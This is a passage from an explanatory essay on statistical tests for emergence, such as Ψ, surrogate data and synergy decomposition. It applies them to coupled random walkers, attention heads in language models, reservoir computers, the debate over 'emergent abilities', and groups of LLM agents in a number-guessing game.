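These results, like the corrected score for the ten thermometers in one room, fit the definition Rosas and colleagues use but are not evidence of interaction. Yuan and colleagues also caution against treating positive scores as proof of emergence.

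### Adding springs between the walkers

Liardi and colleagues then connected neighbouring walkers with springs. If x<sub>i</sub> is walker i's displacement from its resting position, a walker in the middle of the chain follows

x<sub>i</sub>(t + 1) = (1 − θ) x<sub>i</sub>(t) + γ [x<sub>i−1</sub>(t) + x<sub>i+1</sub>(t) − 2x<sub>i</sub>(t)] + noise,

where γ is the strength of the springs and θ is a force that pulls each walker back towards its resting position. The simplest version has γ = θ = 0.

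Stronger springs lower Ψ. Each spring pulls its two walkers equally in opposite directions, so the springs don't affect the centre of mass, and V's information about its own future stays the same. But the springs also hold the walkers closer together, so each walker's position better predicts where the centre will be, which increases the sum that Ψ subtracts. With γ = 0.005 and times of 10 and 20 steps, Ψ for ten walkers falls from 0.09 to about 0.07 nats.

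Liardi and colleagues find that weak coupling does not change the sign of Ψ. Strong coupling can make Ψ negative, as it does for two walkers measured at steps 2 and 4 once γ exceeds about 0.18. If ten walkers always moved identically, each would carry the centre's full 0.347 nats and Ψ would be −3.12.

Liardi and colleagues chose the label "statistically autonomous" because the centre of mass itself behaves as a random walker. It also passes the closure test at any γ, since no walker's position improves a forecast that already uses V. They conclude that the sign of Ψ can indicate emergence or autonomy, but its size does not measure the amount of either. The label fits the independent walkers well, but the centre of mass is just as autonomous when the walkers move as one and Ψ is −3.12, so a negative Ψ does not rule out autonomy.

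### Comparing the score with surrogates

Surrogate data can show whether a score depends on coordination between parts. The analyst shifts each part's record in time by a different random amount, moving readings that run past the end to the start. Each part keeps its own behaviour, including its autocorrelation (the similarity between its successive readings), but the parts no longer line up in time. The analyst then recomputes V and the score from the shifted records, and repeats the procedure several hundred times.

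Shifting requires a stationary system, but free walkers spread out over time. A restoring force of θ = 0.29 makes them stationary, and each walker's position then has a correlation of 0.71 with its position one step later. V again accounts for half the variance in its own next value, so Ψ is again 0.090 nats.

Shifting independent, stationary parts doesn't change their joint statistics, so the surrogates also average 0.090 nats. Subtracting their score from the original leaves nothing. If the analyst had compared the original score with zero instead, the walkers would have counted as emergent.

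The table also includes a second group of ten walkers. At every step, each one moves to 0.71 times the group's average position, plus its own noise, so these walkers clearly interact. The figures are in nats and are calculated for one step ahead.

| Group | Ψ | Ψ after shifting | Corrected Ψ | Corrected Ψ after shifting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent walkers | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Walkers that follow the group average | −0.13 | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.01 |

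The corrected scores of the two groups are almost equal, and only comparison with surrogates distinguishes them. The interacting group's uncorrected score is lower than that of its surrogates, because following the average makes the walkers redundant. An analyst should therefore check for scores both above and below those of the surrogates.

Sas and colleagues measured flocks and fish by their centre of mass, but they do not compare the positive corrected scores with surrogates in their main text. Such a comparison could show how much of each score comes from averaging alone. For the fish, this would mean shifting each fish's track and recalculating everything, including the distances from the centre.

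Another option is to build artificial schools from fish in different recordings. Sas and colleagues used six recordings made in the same tank, so an analyst could form artificial schools by taking one fish from each and compare them with real groups of six. This keeps each fish's response to the walls but removes any response to the other fish in its artificial school. The same method works for nonstationary systems if an experimenter can restart them and take each part from a different run at the same time after the start.

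### Which structure each surrogate destroys

The analyst has to recompute V for every surrogate. If the analyst shifts the walkers but keeps the original V, V still predicts itself but the parts no longer predict V, so the surrogates score about 0.35 nats and the real recording's score looks unusually low. If the analyst instead shuffles V in time, the surrogates score about zero and independent walkers look emergent. If V came from a trained network or a search, the analyst should repeat that step on each surrogate.

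*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) uses several kinds of surrogate to test groups of AI agents that try to make their guesses add up to a hidden number. One kind shuffles identities by randomly reassigning each round's guesses among the agents. The round's total stays the same, but an agent that usually guesses high no longer has a consistent record. This is a good test for specialised roles, but it is useless for identical walkers because swapping their positions leaves the expected Ψ unchanged whether or not they interact.

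Block shuffling cuts the recording into short stretches and rearranges them, which preserves autocorrelation within each stretch. Some of Riedl's tests use blocks of two rounds and rearrange them in the same way for every agent. This keeps the agents aligned with each other but disrupts the order of events, so it tests for predictability over time more than for coordination. With blocks of two steps, the surrogates of the independent walkers would score only about 0.004 nats, so the original score of 0.090 would look significant. A test for coordination should rearrange each part's blocks separately.

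Longer blocks preserve more autocorrelation, but the joins between them still disrupt some of it. With separate blocks of 50 steps, the independent walkers' surrogates score 0.081 nats, slightly below the original. This small difference would be statistically significant in a long enough recording, so the analyst should leave out pairs of readings that straddle a join.

A fourth method scrambles the timing of the frequencies in a recording. *AutoCause* (2026), which describes software for finding causal links in environmental records, uses surrogates made this way that keep each series' values and approximately preserve the strength of each frequency. These surrogates provide a baseline for dependence between variables, but *AutoCause* notes that this baseline does not prove the absence of every causal mechanism. Scrambling also destroys some non-linear patterns within a single part that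 shifting leaves intact, so a difference between the recording and these surrogates might come from the way one part behaves by itself.

Shuffling individual readings is a poor substitute for any of these methods. *Detecting causal associations in large nonlinear time series datasets* (2017) explains that autocorrelation makes chance results vary more than standard tests assume, which increases false positives. For two unrelated series of 10,000 readings, each with a correlation of 0.9 between successive readings, a standard correlation test at the 5% level gives a false positive about 53% of the time.

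### Common drivers

A score above that of shifted surrogates is evidence that the parts are related in time, but they may only be responding to the same outside influence. The ten thermometers in one room, for example, pass this comparison easily. Their corrected Ψ was 0.61 bits, and shifting each thermometer's record separately reduces it to 0.17 bits because the shifted records no longer follow the same temperature at the same moment.

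If the driver was recorded, the analyst can remove its effect before calculating the score. Subtracting the true room temperature from every reading leaves only the thermometers' independent errors, and Ψ falls to zero. If the experimenter can repeat the same sequence of temperatures on several days, the analyst can also build surrogates by taking each thermometer's record from a different day. These surrogates keep the shared response to temperature, so they would score as high as the original data.

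Riedl's agents also have a common driver, because after each round they all receive the same message about whether their total was too high or too low. As a baseline, Riedl therefore simulated agents that respond to the message with a fixed search strategy and do not adapt to one another. This is a stricter control than shifting, but it depends on how well the simulated agents match what the real ones would do without coordinating. Neither method can remove the effect of a driver that nobody recorded or simulated.

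### Testing many macro variables

An analyst who tests 20 unrelated macro variables at the 5% level has a 64% chance of at least one false positive. Different time steps, estimators and ways of processing the data also count as separate attempts if the analyst reports only the best result.

The simplest remedy is to divide the significance level by the number of tests, so 100 tests at the 0.05 level would each require p ≤ 0.0005. The smallest p-value possible with B surrogates is 1/(B + 1), which occurs when none of them scores as high as the original, so each test needs at least 1,999 surrogates. With 25 surrogates per dataset, as in *AutoCause*, a p-value calculated this way could not fall below 0.038.

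A more efficient method is to calculate all 100 scores on every surrogate, keep the highest from each, and compare the best score in the real recording with these maximums. This accounts for similarity between candidates, such as a flock's centre of mass and its average distance from a wall. The analyst should first rescale each candidate's scores by the mean and spread of its surrogate scores, because otherwise slow variables would dominate the maximum.

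A combined test of many recordings can be significant even when few of the individual tests are. Riedl tested 600 groups of agents, and about 3.5% had p-values below 0.05, fewer than the 5% expected by chance. But Fisher's method, which combines the p-values into one test, gave a p-value below 10<sup>−16</sup>. This can happen because moderately low p-values add up. For example, 600 p-values of 0.25 would combine to about 10<sup>−17</sup>, though none is significant alone. The combined result is good evidence that the groups as a whole differ from their surrogates, but it does not identify any particular group as emergent. A small mismatch between data and surrogates, repeated across the 600 groups, could also produce such a low combined p-value.

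### Perturbing the parts

Experiments can distinguish interaction from a common driver when a recording cannot. Warming one thermometer by hand does not change the others, but pushing one of ten coupled walkers a distance d moves its neighbours by γd at the next step.

The experimenter should measure how the other parts respond, because the macro variable may respond in the same way whether or not the parts interact. For example, pushing one of ten walkers a distance d moves their centre of mass by d/10 with or without springs between them, and the springs do not affect the centre's later motion. In a school of fish, the experimenter should startle one fish with something the others cannot detect and check whether their paths change.

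A second kind of perturbation resets the whole system. Liardi and colleagues studied two walkers connected by springs and calculated how much of the walkers' information about their joint next state is synergistic under minimum mutual information. Without springs, the share is exactly half. In the undisturbed system, stronger springs lower the share because they make the walkers' positions more alike, which increases redundancy. When they started the walkers from a maximum-entropy state, which removes this similarity, stronger springs raised the share, at least over short times.

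The effect is small. With γ = 0.2, the synergistic share between the second and third steps is 49.6% if the walkers have been moving normally, and 52.3% if an experimenter first sets their positions independently, with the spread they would have had without springs. The rule is the same in both cases, so an analyst with only an ordinary recording could conclude that coupling reduces synergy even though the dynamics do the opposite.

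### The criteria applied to the same systems

The table compares three systems. Values are in bits and for one step ahead unless marked otherwise. The first system is the three-bit row whose parity persists with probability 0.9, and V is that parity. The second has two unrelated bits that each keep their value with probability 0.9, and V records whether they differ. The third is the group of ten independent walkers with a restoring force, and V is their centre of mass.

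| Criterion | Persistent parity | Two unrelated bits | Independent walkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ψ | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.13 |
| Ψ after shifting each part | 0 | 0.32 | 0.13 |
| Γ, V's information about the future of any single part | 0 | 0 | 0.04 |
| Leakage, the information that the parts add to V's forecast of itself | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Improvement from adding V to a forecast that uses the complete state | 0 | 0 | 0 |
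| Effective information, micro and macro | 0.53 and 0.53 | 1.06 and 0.32 | Undefined |
| Eells's measure, micro and macro (not in bits) | 0.11 and 0.80 | 0.75 and 0.64 | Undefined |

All three macro variables have a positive Ψ and pass the closure test. They all fail the autonomy condition in Seth's 2010 measure, as expected with complete records. Among the information scores, only the comparison with shifted parts distinguishes the persistent parity from the two systems whose parts are unrelated.

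Effective information shows no gain for the parity, as explained earlier. Rosas and colleagues object that this measure can count transitions a system never makes, but their objection does not explain the result here because the parity system visits all eight rows equally often.

Eells's measure, the difference between an effect's probability with and without its cause, is higher for the parity than for individual rows. A row leads to any particular row of the same parity with probability 0.225, and the other seven rows lead there with an average probability of 0.11, a difference of 0.11. For the parity, the difference is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Much of the increase comes from using a less specific effect, since a parity is easier to predict than an exact row.

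The entries for the walkers are undefined because their positions are continuous. *An Exact Theory of Causal Emergence for Linear Stochastic Iteration Systems* notes that Hoel's original framework covers only discrete Markov chains, and extends it to continuous ones. An analyst could also sort the positions into bins, but the result would depend on the number of bins and the range they cover. Eells's measure has a similar problem, since the analyst has to decide which ranges of positions count as the cause and the effect.

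Even the parity's results do not prove that the bits affect one another. Suppose a hidden bit keeps its value with probability 0.9 at each step, and the system then picks a random row whose parity matches the hidden bit. Recordings of this system would have the same statistics as recordings of the original, so every figure calculated from them would be the same. An experimenter could tell the two systems apart by flipping one visible bit. This would change the likely parity of the next row in the original system, but would have no effect on the next row in the system with the hidden bit.

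## Applying the criteria to artificial neural networks

An artificial neural network consists of many simple units joined by weighted connections, and training adjusts the weights. Because the network is a program, a researcher can record the output of every unit, so nothing has to stay hidden as the bit did in the last example. The researcher can also switch off a unit or change its output, then rerun the network on exactly the same input.

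### What can serve as a trajectory

Large language models write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so the activity at each token can count as one time step. Most of these models are transformers, which pass each token through a stack of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads, components that collect information from earlier tokens. Some models also contain "experts", sub-networks of which only a few are active for each token. An analyst can treat heads, experts or individual neurons as the parts.

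Recordings of a transformer are hard to interpret because, once training has fixed the weights, the text so far determines the activity of every head, much as the temperature of a room determines the readings of ten thermometers. From one token to the next, a head can directly affect only heads in higher layers, which use the results of lower layers for earlier tokens. It can affect its own layer and the layers below only by influencing which token the model generates next. If the researcher supplies the text in advance, the head cannot affect those layers at all from one token to the next.

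Recurrent networks are more like flocks, because each neuron's next state depends on the current states of other neurons. The parts are the neurons, and a time step is one update. A feed-forward network that controls an agent, such as a simulated robot, has no memory of earlier time steps. Its units can affect their own later states only through the agent's actions, which change what the agent observes next.

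Training also produces a trajectory, in which the parts are the weights and each adjustment is a time step. But the statistics change throughout training, and a run passes through each stage only once, so estimating probabilities takes many runs. The weights in different runs also don't correspond, because neuron 17 in one network may do the job of neuron 60 in another that started from different random weights.

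### Synergy between attention heads

In *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026) looked for synergy between the parts of language models. The parts were attention heads in models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families, and experts in a fourth model, DeepSeek V2 Lite. Each model wrote 100-token responses to 60 prompts, with tasks ranging from correcting grammar to writing a dialogue about loss. At every token, the researchers recorded the Euclidean length of each part's output vector.

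They then applied integrated information decomposition to every pair of heads, with a time step of one token. Of the sixteen kinds of information the method distinguishes, they used the information that is synergistic at both times and the information that is redundant at both times. They averaged each quantity over all the pairs that include a given head to get that head's synergy and redundancy scores. They then ranked the heads on each score and subtracted one rank from the other.

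Heads in the middle layers ranked as the most synergistic, while those in the early and late layers ranked as the most redundant. DeepSeek's experts showed the same pattern. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues examined saved copies of another model, Pythia-1B, from different stages of training to test whether the pattern came from the transformer design. It was absent at the start and appeared gradually, so the design alone does not produce it.

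Ranks show only relative positions, so the middle layers could score highest even if every head had more redundancy than synergy. The differences in rank also average zero across the model by construction, so unless all layers score the same, some will always look redundant.

A high synergy score doesn't establish that two heads interact. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues define redundancy with the formula I<sub>min</sub>, while Riedl and Rosas describe the same study as using minimum mutual information. With either formula, two unrelated bits that each keep their value nine times in ten have 1.06 bits of persistent synergy and no persistent redundancy. The other fourteen portions, some positive and some negative, cancel out. Heads could therefore rank as synergistic because their activity is steady from token to token and unrelated to that of other heads. An analyst could check this by pairing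 each head's record with another head's from a different response. If the middle layers still ranked highest, the pattern would not depend on heads working together.

### Switching off and retraining the synergistic heads

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues also intervened on the models. They first switched off heads or experts, starting with the most synergistic, and measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed. They gave the damaged model the text the intact model had written, so that one different word could not lead it into a different response. Two further experiments used MATH, a set of mathematics problems. In one, they added random noise to the weights of some parts. In the other, they fine-tuned a small mathematical model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, updating only half of its heads.

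| Intervention | Parts changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Switching off | A growing share, most synergistic first | Next-token probabilities changed more than when parts were switched off in random order |
| Adding noise | The 25% most synergistic, the most redundant, or a random set | MATH accuracy fell most for the synergistic parts and least for the redundant ones |
| Fine-tuning on worked solutions | The most synergistic half, the most redundant half, or a random half | No significant difference in MATH accuracy |
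| Fine-tuning by reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers | The same three choices | Training the synergistic half gave the highest MATH accuracy |

In the last experiment, the synergistic half had an advantage of about 1.4 standard deviations over a random half and 5.0 over the redundant half. These standard deviations measure the spread between training runs, so a large figure need not mean a large gain in accuracy. There were only five runs of each kind, and a 95% interval around 1.4 extends from roughly 0 to 2.8.

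These experiments are good evidence that the ranking identifies important heads, but weaker evidence that those heads are important because of their synergy. The synergistic heads are concentrated in the middle layers, while the random ones come from every layer, and damage to the middle layers might be especially harmful regardless of synergy. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues cite studies that removed middle layers with little loss, which counts against this explanation, but they suspect that those studies used tasks that don't require much integration of information. Comparing high-ranked and low-ranked heads within the same layer would separate the effect of synergy from that of depth.

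The recordings also leave out a lot. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that they did not analyse the multilayer perceptrons, the other main component of each layer, which hold a large share of the weights. They also acknowledge that the length of an output vector is a crude summary. For example, (3, 4) and (−3, −4) have the same length but push the model's internal state in opposite directions.

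Riedl and Rosas point out that the analysis covers only synergy between pairs of heads, so it could miss a parity that three heads encode jointly. Checking larger groups soon takes much more computation, because 1,000 heads form about 500,000 pairs but 166 million groups of three.

Even perfect estimates of synergy would show only where the model combines information. Rosas and colleagues' theorem implies that any pair of heads with synergy has an emergent variable, but that variable may be just the joint state of the two heads. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues do not name a macro variable for the model as a whole, so their results don't show whether one would have a positive Ψ or predict its own future without the heads.

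### Recurrent networks that forecast

In *Evolving reservoir computers reveals bidirectional coupling between predictive power and emergent dynamics*, Tolle, Luppi and colleagues (2024) chose a reservoir computer's forecast as the macro variable V. A reservoir computer is a recurrent network with fixed internal connections, in which training adjusts only the weights that turn the neurons' states into an output. Theirs had 100 neurons and forecast six chaotic systems, including the Lorenz equations, a simplified model of air currents. The forecast is a weighted sum of the neurons' states, so it supervenes on them.

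The researchers adjusted settings such as the density of connections by artificial evolution, in which the better of two networks passes on some of its settings. Ψ rose when they selected for accurate forecasts, and selecting for high Ψ made the forecasts more accurate, apart from occasional short-lived spikes in error. They also sampled 4,000 networks with random settings. For all six systems, when Ψ was positive, the forecast met their standard for success more than 80% of the time in the typical network.

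An accurate forecast is likely to predict its own future values well because it is about as smooth as the system it copies. Tolle and colleagues therefore shuffled the output weights among the neurons, which ruined the forecasts and sharply lowered Ψ. In the networks selected for high Ψ, Ψ was nearly always positive with the trained weights and never positive with the shuffled ones. This is a useful control, but it may change more than V. During a forecast, the network's output becomes its next input, so changing the output weights also changes the neurons' activity. Applying the shuffled weights to the original recording would change only V.

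Tolle and colleagues accept that they have not proved that emergence causes good forecasts, since selection may have acted on some other property that affects both. They also see no way to change emergence directly without changing anything else. Testing what a collective property does is therefore still difficult, even though a researcher can intervene on any neuron.

In *Emergent Generalization by Representation Learning in Artificial Neural Networks*, Rajpal and Goodman (2026) tracked Ψ while training a small "bottleneck" layer between a fixed reservoir of 500 neurons and the output. V was a three-number summary of the bottleneck's activity. While the forecasting error fell steadily, Ψ first fell, then rose to its highest value. The network could forecast systems it had not seen in training only with the bottleneck.

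The reservoir did not change during this training, so its neurons responded to any given input in the same way throughout. The rise in Ψ came entirely from a change in V. Training produced a better macro variable for the same parts, as in McSharry and colleagues' method, although the goal here was accurate forecasting.

With 500 neurons, Ψ can easily be negative, and Rajpal and Goodman treat a less negative value as more emergence. Because Ψ is only a lower bound, a rise could also mean that V's neurons had become less redundant, with no change in synergy. They also analyse the two terms of Ψ separately, and found that forecast errors were lower when V predicted itself well. Among versions of V that predicted themselves equally well, errors were lower when single neurons predicted V poorly. This result fits their view that good forecasts depend on information spread across many neurons.

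A third study, *The Causally Emergent Alignment Hypothesis* (Pigozzi and Levin, 2026), concerns agents trained by trial and error on six tasks, from balancing a pole to surviving in a simple version of Minecraft. Pigozzi and Levin recorded 64 hidden units, divided them into two groups, and measured the synergy between the groups' averages. Synergy scores from the first fifth of training predicted an agent's final reward better than any single standard measure, such as entropy, but the standard measures combined did better in four of the six tasks. Adding the synergy scores to the combined measures improved the predictions in three tasks.

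Half of the tested designs were feed-forward. In those agents, a hidden unit's present state can affect later states only through the environment, so the synergy is a property of the agent and its environment together. Reducing 64 units to two averages also hides any synergy within each half of the units.

### "Emergent abilities" and the dispute about metrics

The best-known claims of emergence in language models use none of these tests. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones lack it, and adds that nobody could predict such abilities by extrapolating from the smaller models. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) reports that Wei and colleagues listed 137 such abilities.

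In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that many of the jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers. Suppose a model has to produce five digits and gets each one right with the same probability, independently of the others. If larger models raise that probability from 0.5 to 0.7, 0.9 and 0.98, the share of completely correct answers goes from 3% to 17%, 59% and 90%. Accuracy on each digit improves gradually, but the score on a test with no partial credit climbs steeply. When Schaeffer and colleagues instead counted the wrong tokens, the curves for arithmetic became much smoother.

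Berti and colleagues object that this metric is a poor measure of arithmetic. If the right answer is 9724 and a model writes 2724, only one digit is wrong but the answer is off by 7,000. They also note that Wei and colleagues had already found sudden jumps on a few tasks, including modular arithmetic, using scores that gave partial credit.

Later work suggests that the metric explanation is incomplete. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) compares models by pre-training loss, a measure of how badly they predict text. On two sets of multiple-choice questions, performance stayed flat until the loss fell below a threshold and then improved. The same threshold appeared when the researchers scored models by the probability they assigned to the right answer, which can change smoothly. But loss does not fully determine ability. Berti and colleagues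 describe two versions of one model that predicted Basque text equally well, yet only one improved suddenly on tests in Basque.

Chance also affects where the jumps appear. In a 2026 study reviewed by Berti and colleagues, Zhao and others trained 200 to 250 small transformers of each size on simple tasks, changing only the random seed. Near the critical size, the results fell into two clusters, failures and successes, and the chance of success rose smoothly with size. If that chance is 10%, 30% and 50% at three sizes, someone who trains one model of each size will see two failures followed by a success about 32% of the time. The jump would be real for those three models, but its position would depend partly on their random seeds.

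Berti and colleagues also report that Sun and Wang analyzed thousands of published models and found no sharp transition on any of twelve benchmarks. This is evidence against a universal threshold, but it does not rule out jumps within individual families of models, because jumps at different model sizes would look like a gradual curve when the families are combined.

### Why a curve over model sizes is not a trajectory

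Neither side of this dispute addresses whether a whole predicts more than its parts. A curve over model sizes shows one score for each of several separate networks. The networks share no heads or neurons, and the curve does not follow any of them over time. Without present and later values of V, an analyst cannot calculate Ψ or leakage from the curve. Riedl and Rosas likewise distinguish synergy from the kind of emergence that Wei and colleagues defined by scale.

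Scores from successive stages of training come closer to an observed trajectory, since they describe one network over time. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, changed abruptly at the same point in training. This is better evidence of a real reorganisation than a jump in one score. But these all measure the whole network, and comparing the whole with its parts would also require recordings of the parts.

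Scaling curves could still support a claim about a phase transition, because that claim is about size. Krakauer and colleagues doubt that the analogy with physics holds, because temperature is a single quantity while "scale" combines the number of weights with a vast body of interdependent text. A researcher could make the comparison fairer by varying the number of weights while keeping the training text fixed, and by training many models at each size.

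### Emergence as a compressed internal description

Krakauer and colleagues apply their general requirement, a shorter description that still predicts, to the inside of a network. However suddenly its accuracy rose, an ability counts as emergent for them only if the network performs the task by means of new, coarser internal variables. They list five conditions and expect at least some of them to hold:

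- Adding components produces a new organisation that has a simpler description.
- A rapid change, such as a phase transition, produces such an organisation.
- The network uses compressed internal representations.
- It discovers a new set of basic elements with which to encode regularities.
- It can use what it learned on one task to solve different ones.

"Large Language Models and Emergence: A Complex Systems Perspective" sets a higher standard for trained networks than for gases or crystals. In "knowledge-out" emergence, many simple parts produce complex behaviour. In "knowledge-in" emergence, a system absorbs structure from a complex environment, as a language model does from text. Training adjusts each weight individually, so it might assemble an ability piece by piece without producing any simpler description. Such an ability could still appear suddenly, but that would not make it emergent.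 A program missing its last control loop also fails until someone adds the loop, and its sudden success is not considered emergence.

They are not convinced that double descent, in which a model's errors fall, rise and fall again as it grows, shows emergence, because it also occurs in ordinary linear regression. They are more persuaded by Guth and Ménard's study of image-recognition networks, in which the peak in errors coincided with a change in the statistical pattern of the weights. Another candidate they accept is a language model whose errors dropped suddenly as it acquired an internal representation of syntax.

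Their argument that people would hardly call a property emergent if extensive training had "programmed" it is harder to apply. Two networks with identical weights behave identically, even if one was trained and the other got its weights from a random draw. If the origin of the weights matters, no recording or intervention can settle whether a network's ability is emergent. The requirement for a compressed internal description does not have this problem, because researchers can look for one in the finished network.

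Berti and colleagues turn that requirement into three checks: whether a simple internal mechanism tracks the ability, whether changing the mechanism changes the behaviour, and whether the individual weights add nothing to predictions of the behaviour once the mechanism is known. They describe work by Yang and others that partly meets these checks. In models from three families, Yang's group found heads that convert tokens into abstract variables, such as the A and B in the pattern ABA. A simple decoder could read the variable from these heads more than 98% of the time, even for tokens it had not seen, and disabling heads helped show what they did. Accurate decoding is evidence for the first check, but other activity in the network may also matter.

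Krakauer and colleagues' most instructive case is OthelloGPT, a transformer trained only on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found that its activity encoded the position on the board. The board has 64 squares, each empty, black or white, so about 101 bits can describe any position, far fewer than a full description of the network's activity would take. Krakauer and colleagues are cautious because another analysis described the supposed board as many separate rules of thumb, and because they see only weak evidence that the network uses the board to choose moves.

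A version of the closure test could help to settle this. An analyst would take the encoded board as V and test whether adding the rest of the network's activity to V improves a forecast of the network's next move. If the improvement were reliably below a tolerance set in advance, the board would be a sufficient summary for forecasting that move. The analyst would then change the encoded position of one piece, leave the rest of the activity alone, and check whether the network's moves were legal on the altered board.

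## Applying the criteria to groups of AI agents

A group of AI agents resembles a flock more closely than a single neural network does. Each agent is a language model that acts repeatedly, and its actions can change what the others do next. The agents are the natural parts, a round of actions is a natural time step, and software can record everything each agent reads and writes.

### Ten agents and a hidden number

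Riedl applied three tests of emergence to groups of ten agents playing a guessing game. In each round, every agent picks a whole number from 0 to 50, and the group wins when the ten numbers add up to a hidden target. The agents cannot see each other's guesses and do not know the group's size. After each round, they all receive the same message, "too high" or "too low". If they all respond the same way, the total swings back and forth across the target, so they need to respond differently from one another.

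Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents with each of three prompts:

- The plain prompt gives the rules and recommends guessing the midpoint of the remaining range.
- The persona prompt adds a character for each agent, such as a Serbian quantum engineer who likes classical music.
- The theory-of-mind prompt adds both a character and an instruction to consider what other agents might guess and to complement them. (Psychologists use "theory of mind" for the ability to reason about what others think.)

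The parts are the agents' guesses, each measured as its difference from an equal share of the target. If the target is 200, each share is 20, and a guess of 25 counts as +5. The macro variable V is the sum of these differences, which is the group's error. Riedl reduced every value to "high" or "low" because the recordings are short. About 23% of the groups finished before the tenth round.

One test uses Ψ. Another, called emergence capacity, measures the synergistic information each pair of agents provides about the pair's next guesses, and takes the median over all pairs. The coalition test measures how much information three agents jointly provide about V's next value (I<sub>3</sub>), and how much more that is than the best pair among them provides (G<sub>3</sub>).

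| Result | Plain | Persona | Theory of mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ψ above surrogates in the typical group | Yes (p ≈ 10<sup>−16</sup>) | Yes (p ≈ 10<sup>−6</sup>) | Yes (p = 0.02) |
| Groups with significant pairwise synergy | 37% | 44% | 18% |
| I<sub>3</sub> above surrogates in the typical group | No (p = 0.97) | No (p = 0.85) | Yes (p ≈ 10<sup>−14</sup>) |
| G<sub>3</sub> | Slightly positive (p = 0.03) | About zero | About zero |

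Riedl concludes that all three kinds of group show some emergence, but only the theory-of-mind prompt turns the agents into an integrated collective. Agents given this prompt also differed most consistently in how high they guessed or how they changed their guesses. Yet the evidence of synergy is weakest for these groups. Three of their agents together provide a lot of information about the group's next error, but hardly more than two do. Riedl accepts that pairwise alignment explains these groups' stability, so they look the most collective mainly because of redundancy. The prompt had also told the agents to complement each other, so their different roles were not entirely spontaneous.

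### How 600 weak results became one strong one

As mentioned earlier, only about 3.5% of the 600 groups had an individually significant Ψ, yet Fisher's method gave a pooled p-value below 10<sup>−16</sup>. The method adds up the logarithms of the individual p-values:

−2 Σ<sub>i</sub> ln p<sub>i</sub>.

If the groups do not differ from their surrogates, all p-values between 0 and 1 should be equally likely, and the sum for 600 groups should be about 1,200, with a standard deviation of 49. Hundreds of moderately low p-values are enough to produce a sum of about 1,650, which gives a pooled p-value of 10<sup>−16</sup>.

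The short games partly explain why so few groups were significant individually. Riedl made the surrogates by rearranging blocks of two rounds. A six-round game has three such blocks, which can be arranged in only six ways, so its p-value cannot fall below 1/6.

Fisher's method assumes that the p-values are independent, which is reasonable here because the groups had separate targets and no contact. It also assumes that the p-values would be evenly spread between 0 and 1 if there were no coordination, which is harder to defend. Riedl's main text describes surrogates that break the alignment between agents, but the appendix describes moving each block in the same way for all ten agents. This preserves the alignment, so it tests for predictability over time more than for coordination.

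Results from a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, suggest that the p-values were not evenly spread. About 3.3% of its groups were individually significant, almost the same share as for GPT-4.1, but the pooled p-value was 1.000. If the p-values were evenly spread, a pooled value so close to 1 would be as surprising as one close to 0. Most of these groups were stuck alternating between too high and too low. In a perfectly alternating game, every two-round block is identical, so rearranging the blocks changes nothing and the p-value is 1. Enough games like this would push the pooled value towards 1, whatever the other groups did.

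Riedl also subtracted the surrogates' median score from each group's Ψ and tested whether the typical difference was positive. This test is less sensitive to how p-values combine, but a positive difference does not mean that Ψ is positive. V has only two values, so Ψ cannot exceed 1 bit. The largest difference was 4.88, so the surrogates' median for that group must have been about −3.9 or lower. The proof that a positive Ψ implies emergence does not cover a negative Ψ that is higher than the surrogates' median.

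### The message that every agent receives

The agents in this game affect each other only through the message after each round, which shows whether V is above or below zero. In effect, a program calculates the macro variable and sends it to every agent, so V is bound to help predict the next round.

Suppose ten simulated agents guess slightly lower after "too high" and slightly higher after "too low", each with its own random error. They have no memory, no roles and no representation of other agents. If the total switches between too high and too low seven times in ten, V gives 0.119 bits of information about its next value and each agent's guess gives 0.006 bits about that same value, so Ψ is about 0.06 bits. Rearranging the rounds in blocks of two lowers Ψ to about 0.01 bits, so these agents would pass the test with a long enough recording.

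Riedl's simulated baseline does not rule out this explanation. Its agents all follow the same fixed search and make no random errors, whereas the real agents choose partly at random. A better baseline would give each simulated agent the same random variation as a real one.

The choice of baseline can reverse the findings. When Riedl sorted guesses into three levels instead of two and removed linear trends, the plain and persona groups passed the test for pairwise synergy and the theory-of-mind groups failed (p = 0.99). Only the theory-of-mind groups passed when compared with the simulated searchers (p = 0.03). Riedl considers the simulated searchers the stricter comparison, which is plausible, but a finding that depends this much on the baseline needs replication.

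### Synergy and success

The interaction between synergy and redundancy in the first ten rounds predicted whether a group would find the number (p = 0.014), but neither measure did so alone. Riedl takes this to mean that groups need both shared aims and different contributions. The evidence for this is thin. Success rates did not differ significantly between the three prompts, and the estimated effect of the theory-of-mind prompt on success through synergy fell just short of significance (p = 0.053). Groups that won before the tenth round had no score, so Riedl had to reweight the others to compensate.

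Riedl repeated the experiment with four other models, using 100 groups for each model and prompt.

| Model | Success with plain, persona and theory-of-mind prompts | Pooled p-value for Ψ | Prompts for which the typical Ψ was significantly above surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11%, 14%, 5.5% | 1.000 | 1 of 3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53%, 59%, 61% | 0.015 | 3 of 3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60%, 75%, 71% | 0.66 | 2 of 3 |
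| Qwen3 235B | 51%, 71%, 58% | 0.0002 | 2 of 3 |

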